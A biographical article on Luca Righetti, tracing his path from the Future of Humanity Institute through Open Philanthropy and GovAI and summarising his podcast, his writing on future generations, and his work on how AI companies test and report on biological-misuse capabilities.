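# Luca Righetti: career and views, from the Future of Humanity Institute to AI biorisk policy

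## Education, posts and current affiliations

Luca Righetti researches how artificial intelligence might help people carry out attacks, especially biological ones. His degree is in economics, and he has worked for a university institute, a government office, a grant-making foundation and a think tank. Since 2024 he has written mostly about how companies should test AI models for dangerous abilities, how much of those tests they should publish, and how to estimate actual risk from test scores. By 2025 he had joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group, where he was a Senior Research Fellow until at least June 2026.

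This work responds to the worry that some people who wanted to do harm have been held back by a lack of skill. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain laboratory biology to anyone who asks. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity specialists at first divided the danger in two. Language models "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, while biological AI models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, "raise the ceiling" for experts. Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, undermine that division because they could help people modify or build harmful biological tools and so get around the safeguards on existing ones.

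In October 2026 the British government announced a new body to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. It has £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models prompt concern about biorisk. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), includes a warning that more capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Righetti works on the empirical question of how far they actually lower those barriers.

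### The terms of AI testing

Most companies know what a product will do before they make it, but Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that nobody can fully predict what a new AI model will be capable of until it exists. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm.

Baking is a harmless example of the problem. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot can teach complete beginners to make croissants. Giving the chatbot a hundred multiple-choice questions about pastry would be quick and cheap, but a high score wouldn't show that a beginner could make a croissant with its help, because much of the skill is manual.

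Or the company could recruit sixty beginners and randomly assign thirty to use a search engine and thirty to use both the search engine and the chatbot. If six people succeed in the first group and twelve in the second, the chatbot has raised the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Researchers call that gain *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other tools. The company needs the first group for comparison because some of the twelve who succeeded with the chatbot would have managed with only a search engine.

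When the company releases its chatbot, it publishes a *system card* (some companies call it a model card), a report that describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. A reader would want to know how hard the test questions were and how a professional pastry cook scores on them. Without the cook's score, which researchers call an expert baseline, the reader can't tell whether a chatbot that scores 70 per cent is mediocre or as good as anyone alive. Righetti has pressed AI companies on these same questions, but for tests about laboratory procedures instead of croissants.

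### Cambridge, Oxford and Whitehall, to 2021

Righetti has a BA in economics from the University of Cambridge. His employers' published biographies don't give the year, and they differ slightly on what he did next.

Righetti and Fin Moorhouse, his friend and podcast co-host, wrote an article on future generations for the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* (CJLPA). According to an early profile on the journal's site, *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, Righetti had worked on climate change with the Oxford Martin School, on institutional design with the Simon Institute and on cyberspace with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Oxford Martin School funds teams from different disciplines to work on global problems. The Simon Institute is a Geneva think tank that advises international organisations on long-term risks, and the Berkman Klein Center studies the internet and society.

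Open Philanthropy's *Luca Righetti* page, a later staff biography, omits all three and instead lists a job as research assistant at the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment. The Smith School and the Oxford Martin School are both part of the University of Oxford and support climate research, so the two biographies may describe one job involving both schools or two separate jobs. Only the later one gives a job title, and neither gives dates.

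Both biographies list his next post as Research Scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big questions about the human future, including the risks of human extinction and of advanced AI. It was small but had a lot of influence on the people who now work on those risks. Moorhouse was also a Research Scholar there, and assisted Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, more than two years after Righetti left. According to FHI, the university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

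From FHI, Righetti went to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit that the business and digital departments set up in 2018 to coordinate national AI policy. The government later absorbed it into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When CJLPA recorded his details, he had not yet started the job ("will be an advisor"), and Open Philanthropy later described him as having "briefly" been a policy advisor. He therefore held the post after starting at FHI and very probably before December 2021. It is his only known job in government, and no biography connects him with a particular policy or document.

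The journal's page is dated April 2025, when someone opened the web account, but its text must predate December 2021, because Righetti had a new employer by then.

### Open Philanthropy, from December 2021

That month Righetti joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funds work on global health, scientific research and global catastrophic risks, meaning events such as a severe pandemic that would seriously harm people across the world. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Both names appear on some of its older work. For example, Berger and Oehlsen's essay now has an editor's note that it was first published under the former name.

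Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within twenty years. Because so few people then worked on AI safety, it funded academic research, new institutions and training. Berger and Oehlsen now include tests for dangerous capabilities, in biology and other fields, among the work the organisation values and partly funds.

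Righetti's own work there is harder to establish. His title was Research Fellow, but his staff biography, still unchanged in May 2024, does not describe his duties. The best evidence is the essays on AI and biological risk that he published in 2024. One of them criticised the tests that OpenAI had run on a new model. In it he named Open Philanthropy as his employer and disclosed that it had funded two of the three tests he discussed. He wrote in a personal capacity, so the essay is evidence of his own views and interests, not of the organisation's position. There is no record of whether he helped choose those grants or any others.

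Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of FHI, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute, where Righetti has spent much of his career, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that these organisations share its assumptions about AI risk. In response, Berger and Oehlsen point to two papers on AI and biological weapons from groups they had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. They also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that argued against their own thinking. These examples are decent evidence that the donor does not pay for particular conclusions, but weaker evidence that it does not influence the choice of topics,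 since both bioweapons papers took it for granted that the subject deserved study.

### GovAI and its neighbours

Righetti moved to GovAI in late 2024 or 2025. He still gave Open Philanthropy as his employer in late 2024, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) lists GovAI as his only affiliation.

GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, founded it inside FHI, and it became independent in 2021, so in a sense Righetti was returning to a branch of an earlier employer. In a job advertisement, *People Operations Manager*, GovAI mentions staff in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and credits its research on "cooperative AI" with leading to a $15 million foundation. It has close ties to the people it hopes to influence. Its affiliates include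 several Google DeepMind employees and Jade Leung, who is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. GovAI states on its reports and blog posts that their authors speak for themselves and not for the organisation.

In April 2026, Righetti led a team on national security risks from advanced AI, according to his GovAI page. Most of the publications listed there are about biology. The others include a report on terrorist bomb plots, an estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime, and a paper on what European rules should require companies to disclose about how they intend their models to behave.

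The published list probably understates his work. Righetti also offered to supervise trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. On MATS's *Luca Righetti* page, as of June 2026, he warned applicants that projects on biological misuse might end as memos and briefings for decision-makers rather than papers, because the subject is sensitive. The projects he had in mind included reporting standards, independent reviews of model cards, and threat models, which set out who might cause a harm, how they might do it and what obstacles they would face.

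On the same page he listed two other roles, one of them as a collaborator at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), where he said he helped make system cards and evaluations more rigorous. METR is a nonprofit that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, and is best known for measuring the length and difficulty of tasks AI models can complete on their own. METR's *Luca Righetti* page, also as of June 2026, listed his affiliation as GovAI, which fits an outside collaborator better than a staff member.

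The other role was Senior Advisor at the Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock showed that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predict world events with unusual and measurable accuracy. According to its *About FRI*, the institute assembles panels of these forecasters and subject experts to make predictions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Righetti's title there rests on his own statement, but there is stronger evidence that he worked with the institute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) lists him as second author, with Tetlock and others from the institute as co-authors.

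### Since June 2026

Righetti's latest known GovAI publication is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), written with Bhuvana Sudarshan, a research scholar there. It turns from what models can do to the safeguards around them. Sudarshan and Righetti complain that there is no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work. They want companies to report results on shared tests, including how often a safeguard blocks a harmless question and how easily a user can get past it. They also want a separate report for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. They want safeguards to tighten as uplift grows, with special access for vetted scientists. They concede that current evaluations mostly test the model itself and miss other defences, such as access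 controls and monitoring after release.

Righetti is not a named author on GovAI's later publications. Sudarshan wrote *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, with Rebecca Hersman. In October she was the first author of *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which calls, among other things, for companies to report biological uplift in a standard format. The October paper's author list ends in "et al.", so it may include Righetti.

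GovAI's *Team* page did not list him among its staff, affiliates or adjunct fellows on 26 November 2026 or a week earlier. He most likely left between June and mid-November. GovAI's pages give no reason or new employer, and it is unclear whether his roles at METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have also changed.

Righetti's online biographies can be out of date. In June 2026 the home page of Hear This Idea, the podcast he presents with Moorhouse, still listed him as a Research Fellow at Open Philanthropy. He had left that job by 2025, and the organisation no longer used that name.

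## Podcasting and the case for future generations, 2019 to 2023

### Hear This Idea

Righetti and Moorhouse launched the podcast *Hear This Idea* in December 2019, when they were Cambridge undergraduates, and Righetti has presented it for longer than he has held any job. Their launch post is dated 2 December, according to the podcast's entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. The presenters describe the podcast as a showcase for new thinking from effective altruism, philosophy and the social sciences.

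Each episode is a long interview, usually with one presenter. In 2023 episodes ran from 32 minutes to more than three hours. Each has a write-up on the website that links to the books and papers discussed, often with a full transcript. Guests tend to finish by suggesting research they would like someone to do and three things to read. On the Hear This Idea home page, the presenters call the show "an entirely personal project" unconnected to their employers.

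The ninth episode of *Hear This Idea*, which My Podcast Data dates to April 2020, was an hour-long conversation with a Cambridge mathematics student about planning and good habits. By May 2022 the guests included the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Bryan Caplan. That July the presenters marked their fiftieth episode by interviewing each other. According to the show notes on Chartable, a podcast-tracking site, they talked about how the show began, its "near-disasters", the mistakes they might still be making, and whether they should argue with guests more.

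The podcast then shifted towards the subjects Righetti now works on. Biosecurity came up repeatedly from 2022, and in February 2023 the presenters told listeners to expect a run of episodes on AI. Of the sixteen numbered episodes between March and December 2023, at least seven dealt with AI or the chips it runs on. One guest was Ben Garfinkel, then acting director of GovAI. The show still covered a range of subjects, with episodes that year on malaria vaccines, cash transfers and farmed animals.

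The podcast has slowed down a lot since. There were eight numbered episodes in 2024 and two in 2025. The latest, number 84, came out on 1 November 2025 and features the economist Dean Spears on the case for a larger population. In the episode notes, Moorhouse and Righetti said they were back from a hiatus and would publish less often. They had released no more episodes by April 2026, but they have not said that the show is over.

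### Institutions for the Long Run

The presenters' interest in catastrophes was partly tied to a political argument, which they set out in the CJLPA article *Institutions for the Long Run* (Moorhouse and Righetti, 2021). They argue that future people matter and political institutions ought to reflect that; that existing institutions don't take future people's interests seriously enough, especially in managing risks, for reasons that economics and psychology can explain; and that reform is both promising and feasible.

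This is a political idea related to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It starts from a weaker claim, since a reader could accept that future people deserve some weight in government without thinking that they should be one of its top priorities.

The article explains the neglect with the median voter theorem, a standard result about two-party elections. Suppose seven voters must choose between two parties on flood defences, and each votes for the party closest to their own view. One wants to spend £1 million, the next £2 million, and so on up to £7 million. Each party does best by proposing £4 million, the middle voter's preference, because any other figure loses to it. If four people who live on the flood plain then gain the vote, and each wants £10 million spent, the middle voter of the eleven wants £6 million and both parties move to that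 figure. Before they could vote, the four had no effect on the result, however much they stood to lose.

People born in 2100 will also depend on those flood defences, but they can't vote on them. The theorem needs some simplifying assumptions, so *Institutions for the Long Run* supports it with historical evidence. The economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny found that when American states gave women the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment, government spending rose immediately and divorce laws became more progressive. Toke Aidt, Jayasri Dutta and Elena Loukoianova studied Europe between 1830 and 1938, as countries gradually dropped class restrictions on voting. They found that the change led to more spending on infrastructure and internal security.

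These are good reasons to think that policy follows the electorate, but they apply only partly to future people. Unlike women and working men once they had the vote, unborn people cannot say what they want, so every scheme to represent them gives power to living people who must guess. The neglect of future people is also less complete than the theorem implies, since many voters care what happens to their grandchildren.

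For their reforms, Moorhouse and Righetti describe four kinds and say that they draw throughout on work by the philosopher Tyler John. John and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had their own list of four in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, and the article's four are probably the same or close to it:

- research institutions and archivists inside government, to supply information about long-run effects;
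- posterity impact assessments, which estimate what a proposed law would do to future generations;
- futures assemblies, meaning citizens' assemblies that speak for future people;
- a legislative chamber for future generations.

The proposals vary in strength. It could be left to voters to punish a government that ignored an impact assessment. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the chapter describes a tougher version, in which a government might have to take out insurance before adopting a particularly risky policy. The assemblies would set their own agenda and publish their results, but a chamber of parliament would presumably also vote on laws.

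In *Against future generations*, the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys argues that appeals to future people blur the question of who owes what to whom, and let governments neglect urgent duties to people alive today while seeming to accept duties to an abstract future. He is writing about climate debates, but the worry also applies to parliamentary reform. A minister could point to a new futures assembly as proof that the government cares about future generations and still leave this year's flood victims without help.

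The emphasis on risk in the article's second claim suggests the reply that preparing for a pandemic protects both living people and, later, their descendants, so there is little to trade off between them. This reply is weaker where the interests of different generations conflict, as when one generation must make a sacrifice for a benefit that only later ones will enjoy.

Experience so far doesn't settle whether reform can change decisions, which is the kind of feasibility that matters. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* judges the results of such experiments mixed. The commissioner's 2025 report is 147 pages long and covers climate targets, the Welsh language, cultural funding cuts, wages in public procurement and young people's mental health. Much of that concerns people alive now, which should reassure Humphreys a little. The report's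 breadth also suggests that an office responsible for the whole future can end up commenting on nearly every area of policy.

### The Amplify grants

In October 2022 the podcasters also became small-scale funders. In *Announcing Amplify creative grants*, Moorhouse, Righetti and Tremlett (2022) offered grants of $500 to $10,000 for podcasts and other media about reducing threats to humanity's survival, fixing pressing global problems and improving the long-run future. The money could pay for equipment, the applicant's time or outside help. Toby Tremlett, a writer and podcaster, handled the applications, with input from the other two. Hear This Idea's *Amplify creative grants* shows that the funders preferred projects for audiences that existing shows didn't reach, particularly people who don't speak English, and had little interest in another general introduction to effective altruism.

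In a comment under *Announcing Amplify creative grants*, one reader questioned whether funding new podcasts was the best use of the money. The reader guessed that a new podcast might reach between 100 and 10,000 people per episode, whereas Lex Fridman's interview show reached between one and ten million. The reader suggested that paying a show like that to invite suitable guests might do more good, but noted that it already invited some of them without being paid. The scheme's preference for neglected audiences is a partial answer, since a large English-language show wouldn't reach Hindi speakers.

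The announced backer was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes how the fund gave part-time grantmakers budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend as they saw fit. By 22 October the Amplify team had enough good applications to use up its initial funding, and FTX collapsed the next month.

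Moorhouse and Righetti decided not to use FTX's money. According to a footnote to Hear This Idea's *Amplify grantees*, they found a new, unnamed donor with help from the Nonlinear Emergency Fund, and this donor paid for every grant.

They announced eleven funded projects in March 2023. Two were in Spanish, one was in French, and one mixed Hindi and English. The others included a podcast on bioethics, a video introduction to forecasting, a blog about space governance, and How I Learned to Love Shrimp, a podcast on animal advocacy that later appeared as a bonus episode on Hear This Idea. If every grant stayed within the advertised limit, the scheme cost at most $110,000.

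### How hard is it to make a biological weapon?

In August 2022, Moorhouse told Hear This Idea listeners that he and Righetti had been using the podcast to learn about biosecurity. He was introducing the episode *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, which he hosted alone. Esvelt runs a biotechnology group at MIT, and Sandbrink was then a doctoral student at the Future of Humanity Institute.

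Esvelt criticised research that looks for dangerous viruses in nature before they reach people. He generously assumed that finding a virus would guarantee that it never spilled over into humans. Nature probably holds hundreds of viruses that could cause a pandemic, so any one of them has perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of doing so this century. The benefit of finding a virus is removing that chance. But the finders would have to publish its genome to get anyone to act, and Esvelt thought that tens of thousands of people had the skills to build a virus from a genome. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody does, the world should expect about one deliberate pandemic in a century, which makes the expected harm a hundred times the benefit.

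A 1 per cent yearly chance compounds to about 63 per cent over a hundred years, but that hardly changes the conclusion. It depends much more on the 1 per cent figure, which Esvelt offered as a supposition. If the chance were one in 10,000 a year, the harm and the benefit would be equal.

His policy was to "delay, detect, defend". He wanted governments and scientists to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, partly by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would detect outbreaks by sequencing waste water from aircraft and airports and looking for any genetic material that was growing exponentially. They would defend people with much better protective equipment and, if safety studies went well, far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet that kills airborne microbes.

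Sandbrink agreed with most of this but wanted a more open conversation about risky research, including in medical fields where researchers had never thought of their work as dangerous. Esvelt wasn't sure that drawing attention to those fields would do more good than harm, because a warning also reaches reckless people. They also disagreed about DNA screening. Sandbrink feared that a slow launch would let commercial rivals fill the gap and make a universal system harder to build. Esvelt replied that no company could compete with a free service, which he expected FTX and Open Philanthropy, by then Righetti's employer, to pay for.

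In December 2023, Righetti hosted a guest from the other side of the argument, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University and wrote the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. According to the university's *Hear This Idea* (2024), her central point is that officials and security experts underestimate how hard biological weapons are to acquire.

In the Hear This Idea episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that experience with nuclear weapons had misled experts and officials about bioweapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so experts learned to see getting the materials as the main obstacle to making weapons. Biological materials and equipment have ordinary uses and are fairly easy to buy, so officials concluded that bioweapons must be easy to make. She thinks the real barrier is knowledge,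 especially tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and struggle to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist can see that cells look "happy" without being able to explain what that means.

Her evidence came largely from interviews with former weapons scientists. Leading virologists at a new Soviet institute took about five years to learn the work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American veterans said they had needed about two decades. When one Soviet institute sent another a sample and 400 pages of documents, the second failed for two years, then needed three more with the original scientists on site. Secrecy makes the work harder because it keeps colleagues from sharing what they know and leads rulers to appoint loyal people over competent ones.

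She and Esvelt were partly talking about different cases. Most of her examples are programmes that started with little relevant expertise, whereas he was worried about trained people and a virus that would spread by itself. She accepted that working biologists start well ahead of novices, but said that skill with one organism doesn't transfer to another. If that is right, Esvelt's tens of thousands is too high and his 1 per cent may be as well. Neither interview settles the matter, because her cases are old and his figure is a guess. Righetti thanks all three guests in his 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism.

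He did argue with this guest, suggesting that past programmes might have failed because of bad managers and that a better manager might succeed. He also suggested that new tools might eventually lower the barriers, even if this took years. When she proposed studying how often predictions about new technology had come true, he pointed out that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated how far the price of solar power would fall.

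They also disagreed about what AI might do. Righetti imagined an assistant that could look at a dish of cells, judge whether they were healthy and suggest what had gone wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture that kind of knowledge. She wouldn't rule out AI helping to make a weapon, but she wanted estimates of how much it would help, and whom. She also said that chatbots invented quotations and sources, which could lead a non-expert to waste time on something that wouldn't work. That complaint was fair in 2023 and weakens as models become more accurate, but her point about manual skill doesn't depend on it.

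Righetti's answer to "whom" was people who could make a weapon with the tool but not without it. Novices may not be the most important people in that group. A guest later interviewed by Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that the field had focused too much on novices and that people of middling ability posed the greater danger.

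## The case for harder tests and fuller reporting

### Running out of tests

Righetti had asked podcast guests how hard it is to make a biological weapon. In 2024 he began asking how an AI company could tell whether its model made this easier. His first essay on the question, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a blog created by his Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra. It is dated 20 August on Ghost, the blog's publishing platform.

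Righetti asks the reader to imagine running such a company. Its model scores in the top 1 per cent at the Biology Olympiad, but sceptics object that anyone could look up the answers. So the company commissions questions that a search engine can't answer. The UK's AI Safety Institute had already commissioned such questions, and the best models did as well on them as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and access to the internet.

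That result concerns only knowledge. Laboratory workers also have to adapt a written method, called a protocol, to their own equipment and work out what went wrong when it fails. FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, tested models on this kind of troubleshooting and found that they did much worse than PhD researchers. This finding is reassuring for the company, because a model that can't fix an expert's protocol probably won't get a beginner through one.

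If next year's model passes, the company has to compare beginners in a real laboratory, with and without the model, because they may not know what to ask it or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Righetti thinks critics will have credible objections even if the model helps the beginners.

A poor score on any of these tests is reassuring, but a good score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but a person who manages the length may still fail to cross. Righetti worries about what will happen when models pass every test. He thought this could come as soon as 2025 or 2026, and noted that accuracy on one set of 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Once a company's model passed everything, the company would have lost its evidence of safety without gaining evidence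 of danger. Officials could reasonably refuse to order a pause, or to make companies secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Righetti cites the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

On the troubleshooting test, "next year" came 23 days later, when OpenAI released a model that scored slightly above FutureHouse's experts.

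### The gold standard trial

Righetti proposes starting with a test that nearly everyone would accept as proof of danger, then working backwards to something practical. He sketches a randomised controlled trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000 and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage, and has to find a method, buy equipment and learn the manual skills alone. They have perhaps three months, and anyone who succeeds earns a lot of money.

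He isn't sure that anyone should run exactly this trial, which would cost far more than any test companies had announced and might be unethical. To make it safer, he suggests using a defective virus that would cause mild, treatable symptoms at worst, having an expert ready to step in, and giving the most dangerous steps to a separate trusted team. People would still argue about who counts as a non-expert and which virus is a fair choice. He also doesn't know whether 5 per cent of participants succeeding should be enough to trigger action, or 50 per cent. Researchers have since run a different wet-lab trial with novices.

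A trial would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 5 per cent success rate from a 1 per cent one. At $50,000 per person, the two groups would cost $28 million, before laboratory and staff costs. It would also be hard to run such a trial fast enough to keep up with new models. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July and the card for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later.

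One reader objected that the need for basic laboratory skill is a weak safeguard. The reader had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, and thought that many people with a month's laboratory experience could teach a layperson the basics. This is a good point about pipetting, but a weaker one about the rest of the work, which took the weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed years to learn. The trial would measure how much a lack of skill holds people back, so the objection is more a reason to recruit some people with a little training than a reason not to run the trial. The reader also wanted several levels of test for several levels of danger, which seems compatible with Righetti's plan.

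Asked what it would mean if most people in both groups succeeded, Righetti replied that this would be bad, but that the AI would not be making the difference, so safeguards on models would probably be the wrong way to reduce the risk. A government would still want to know, because it would have to look for other defences, such as screening DNA orders.

### What OpenAI's tests could show

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (21 November 2024), Righetti applied the same reasoning to a real release. OpenAI had launched o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, that September. In its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) rated the model a "medium" biological risk. It concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because they would need "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

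That second judgement was important because OpenAI's rules at the time defined "high" risk to include meaningful help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The company had promised not to release a high-risk model until safeguards brought the risk back down, but it had made no special promise about medium-risk models.

OpenAI was developing a hands-on test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview without any results from it. The company used three multiple-choice tests as early indicators. For each test, Righetti asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it. OpenAI's conclusion required both to be true.

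| Test | Questions | o1-preview without safety training | Near-final o1-preview with it | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (fixing faulty protocols) | 108 | 74.5% | 73.1% | about 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | no figure given | 69.1% | 66.7% | no figure given |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning multi-step DNA work) | 33 | 39.4% | 36.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

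The model's scores are OpenAI's. The expert scores come from FutureHouse, which built the first and third tests, because OpenAI left them out.

ProtocolQA is the easiest of the three, so a clear failure would have been good evidence of safety, but the model didn't fail. OpenAI notes in the text that the final version scored 81 per cent, about two questions better than the experts, who could search the internet.

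The Gryphon test, from a biosecurity consultancy, covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at every stage of making a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview, which scored 69 per cent, "non-trivially" outperformed its older model GPT-4o, which scored 66.7 per cent. Righetti thought a gain of 2.4 points looked pretty trivial, and the version with safety training showed no gain. His main complaint was that there was no expert score for comparison. Tests like this often contain bad questions. In one popular benchmark, only 43 per cent of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar faults, a score of 69 per cent might already match an expert's.

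Cloning Scenarios is the only test on which the model clearly fell short of the experts, scoring about halfway between their result and the 20 per cent it would get by guessing. The test has only 33 questions, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way, and even at the top of that range the model is below the experts. But FutureHouse designed the test to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

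The model also had to answer in one go, whereas a person could break a problem into parts with its help. On some earlier long-form questions, novices with only the internet scored 20 to 30 per cent and novices with GPT-4o scored 50 to 70, though the model alone may have scored close to zero. Righetti pieced those figures together from several OpenAI documents and warned that the questions might have changed between documents. He also reported that the US AI Safety Institute found no clear effect on the cloning test when it gave models DNA software, which didn't help his case.

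His figures mostly match the system card, with two slips. He described 74.5, 69.1 and 39.4 per cent as scores of a "near-final" model, but OpenAI attributes them to a research version without the usual safety training. This doesn't weaken his argument, since a version that refuses less better shows what the model can do. He also counted 41 cloning questions and found it odd that four of OpenAI's five results were exactly 39.4 per cent. With 33 questions, that score means 13 right answers, and four identical results are less surprising.

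OpenAI's other evidence was mixed. Biologists who compared the model's long-form answers with experts' answers judged the model's easier to carry out in a laboratory 74 per cent of the time, though nobody tried them out. But OpenAI also found that its models could not yet reliably do a laboratory assistant's computer tasks by themselves.

Righetti concluded only that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. The evidence supports him. He credited the company with setting out definitions, raising its risk rating and publishing enough for an outsider to check, and noted that other companies published much less. The company that disclosed the most therefore got the detailed criticism, which gives companies an awkward incentive to disclose less.

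Righetti disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Cotra, who edited the blog, had investigated the ProtocolQA grant. The connection gave them both a reason to want companies to use these tests, but Righetti judged that Cloning Scenarios might not be very relevant to weapons.

The developer of BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, raised the most technical objection, having found that models with similar ProtocolQA scores could differ widely on BioLP-bench. Righetti suggested comparing each model's score with the experts' score on the same test instead. Experts got 79 per cent on ProtocolQA and 38 per cent on BioLP-bench, and o1-preview got 81 and 36, so BioLP-bench might simply be twice as hard.

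The developer accepted that for o1-preview but was referring to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which scored 48 and 53 per cent on ProtocolQA but 7 and 17 per cent on BioLP-bench. Expert baselines don't explain that gap. The experts also differed, as BioLP-bench used graduate students and ProtocolQA used scientists with PhDs. A company that wants to show its model clearly fails therefore needs more than one test.

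### A standard for reports

Righetti's complaints grew into a checklist, and the checklist into a reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for how companies should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Righetti was one of the eight authors, who came from GovAI, METR, Stanford and the biosecurity group SecureBio, among other places. They consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. They want a reader to be able to find in one document:

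- which threat the test bears on, what scores would count as evidence for or against danger, and a sample question;
- how many questions there were, and who wrote and marked them;
- which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to get the best out of it;
- the scores, with margins of error and results under other conditions;
- how human experts did, or why there is no such comparison;
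- what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed.

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest. For example, a report that gives the number and qualifications of the company's human experts earns half a point, and earns the full point if it also explains how the company recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues don't think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

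STREAM's criteria cover only the reporting, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model is safe or that the tests were good. The first version also leaves out uplift trials and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help. These are closer to the harder tests that Righetti had called for, so STREAM is most useful for reporting easier tests, whose results he trusts least.

Companies can fairly object that some details would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into tiers in its *Issue Brief*. It would publish main findings and public benchmark results but keep full threat models and in-depth methods within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues let a company withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them. This is a sensible compromise,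 although the public has to trust the independent body.

While drafting STREAM, the authors tried the scoring on several existing company reports and had five people grade two recent ones to check whether their scores agreed. Three of the authors, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later used the finished version in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete explanation of what results would have changed the conclusion.

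Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-reported test in the Gemini document met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, at least in part, and the best-reported one in the Claude document met 11 of 23.

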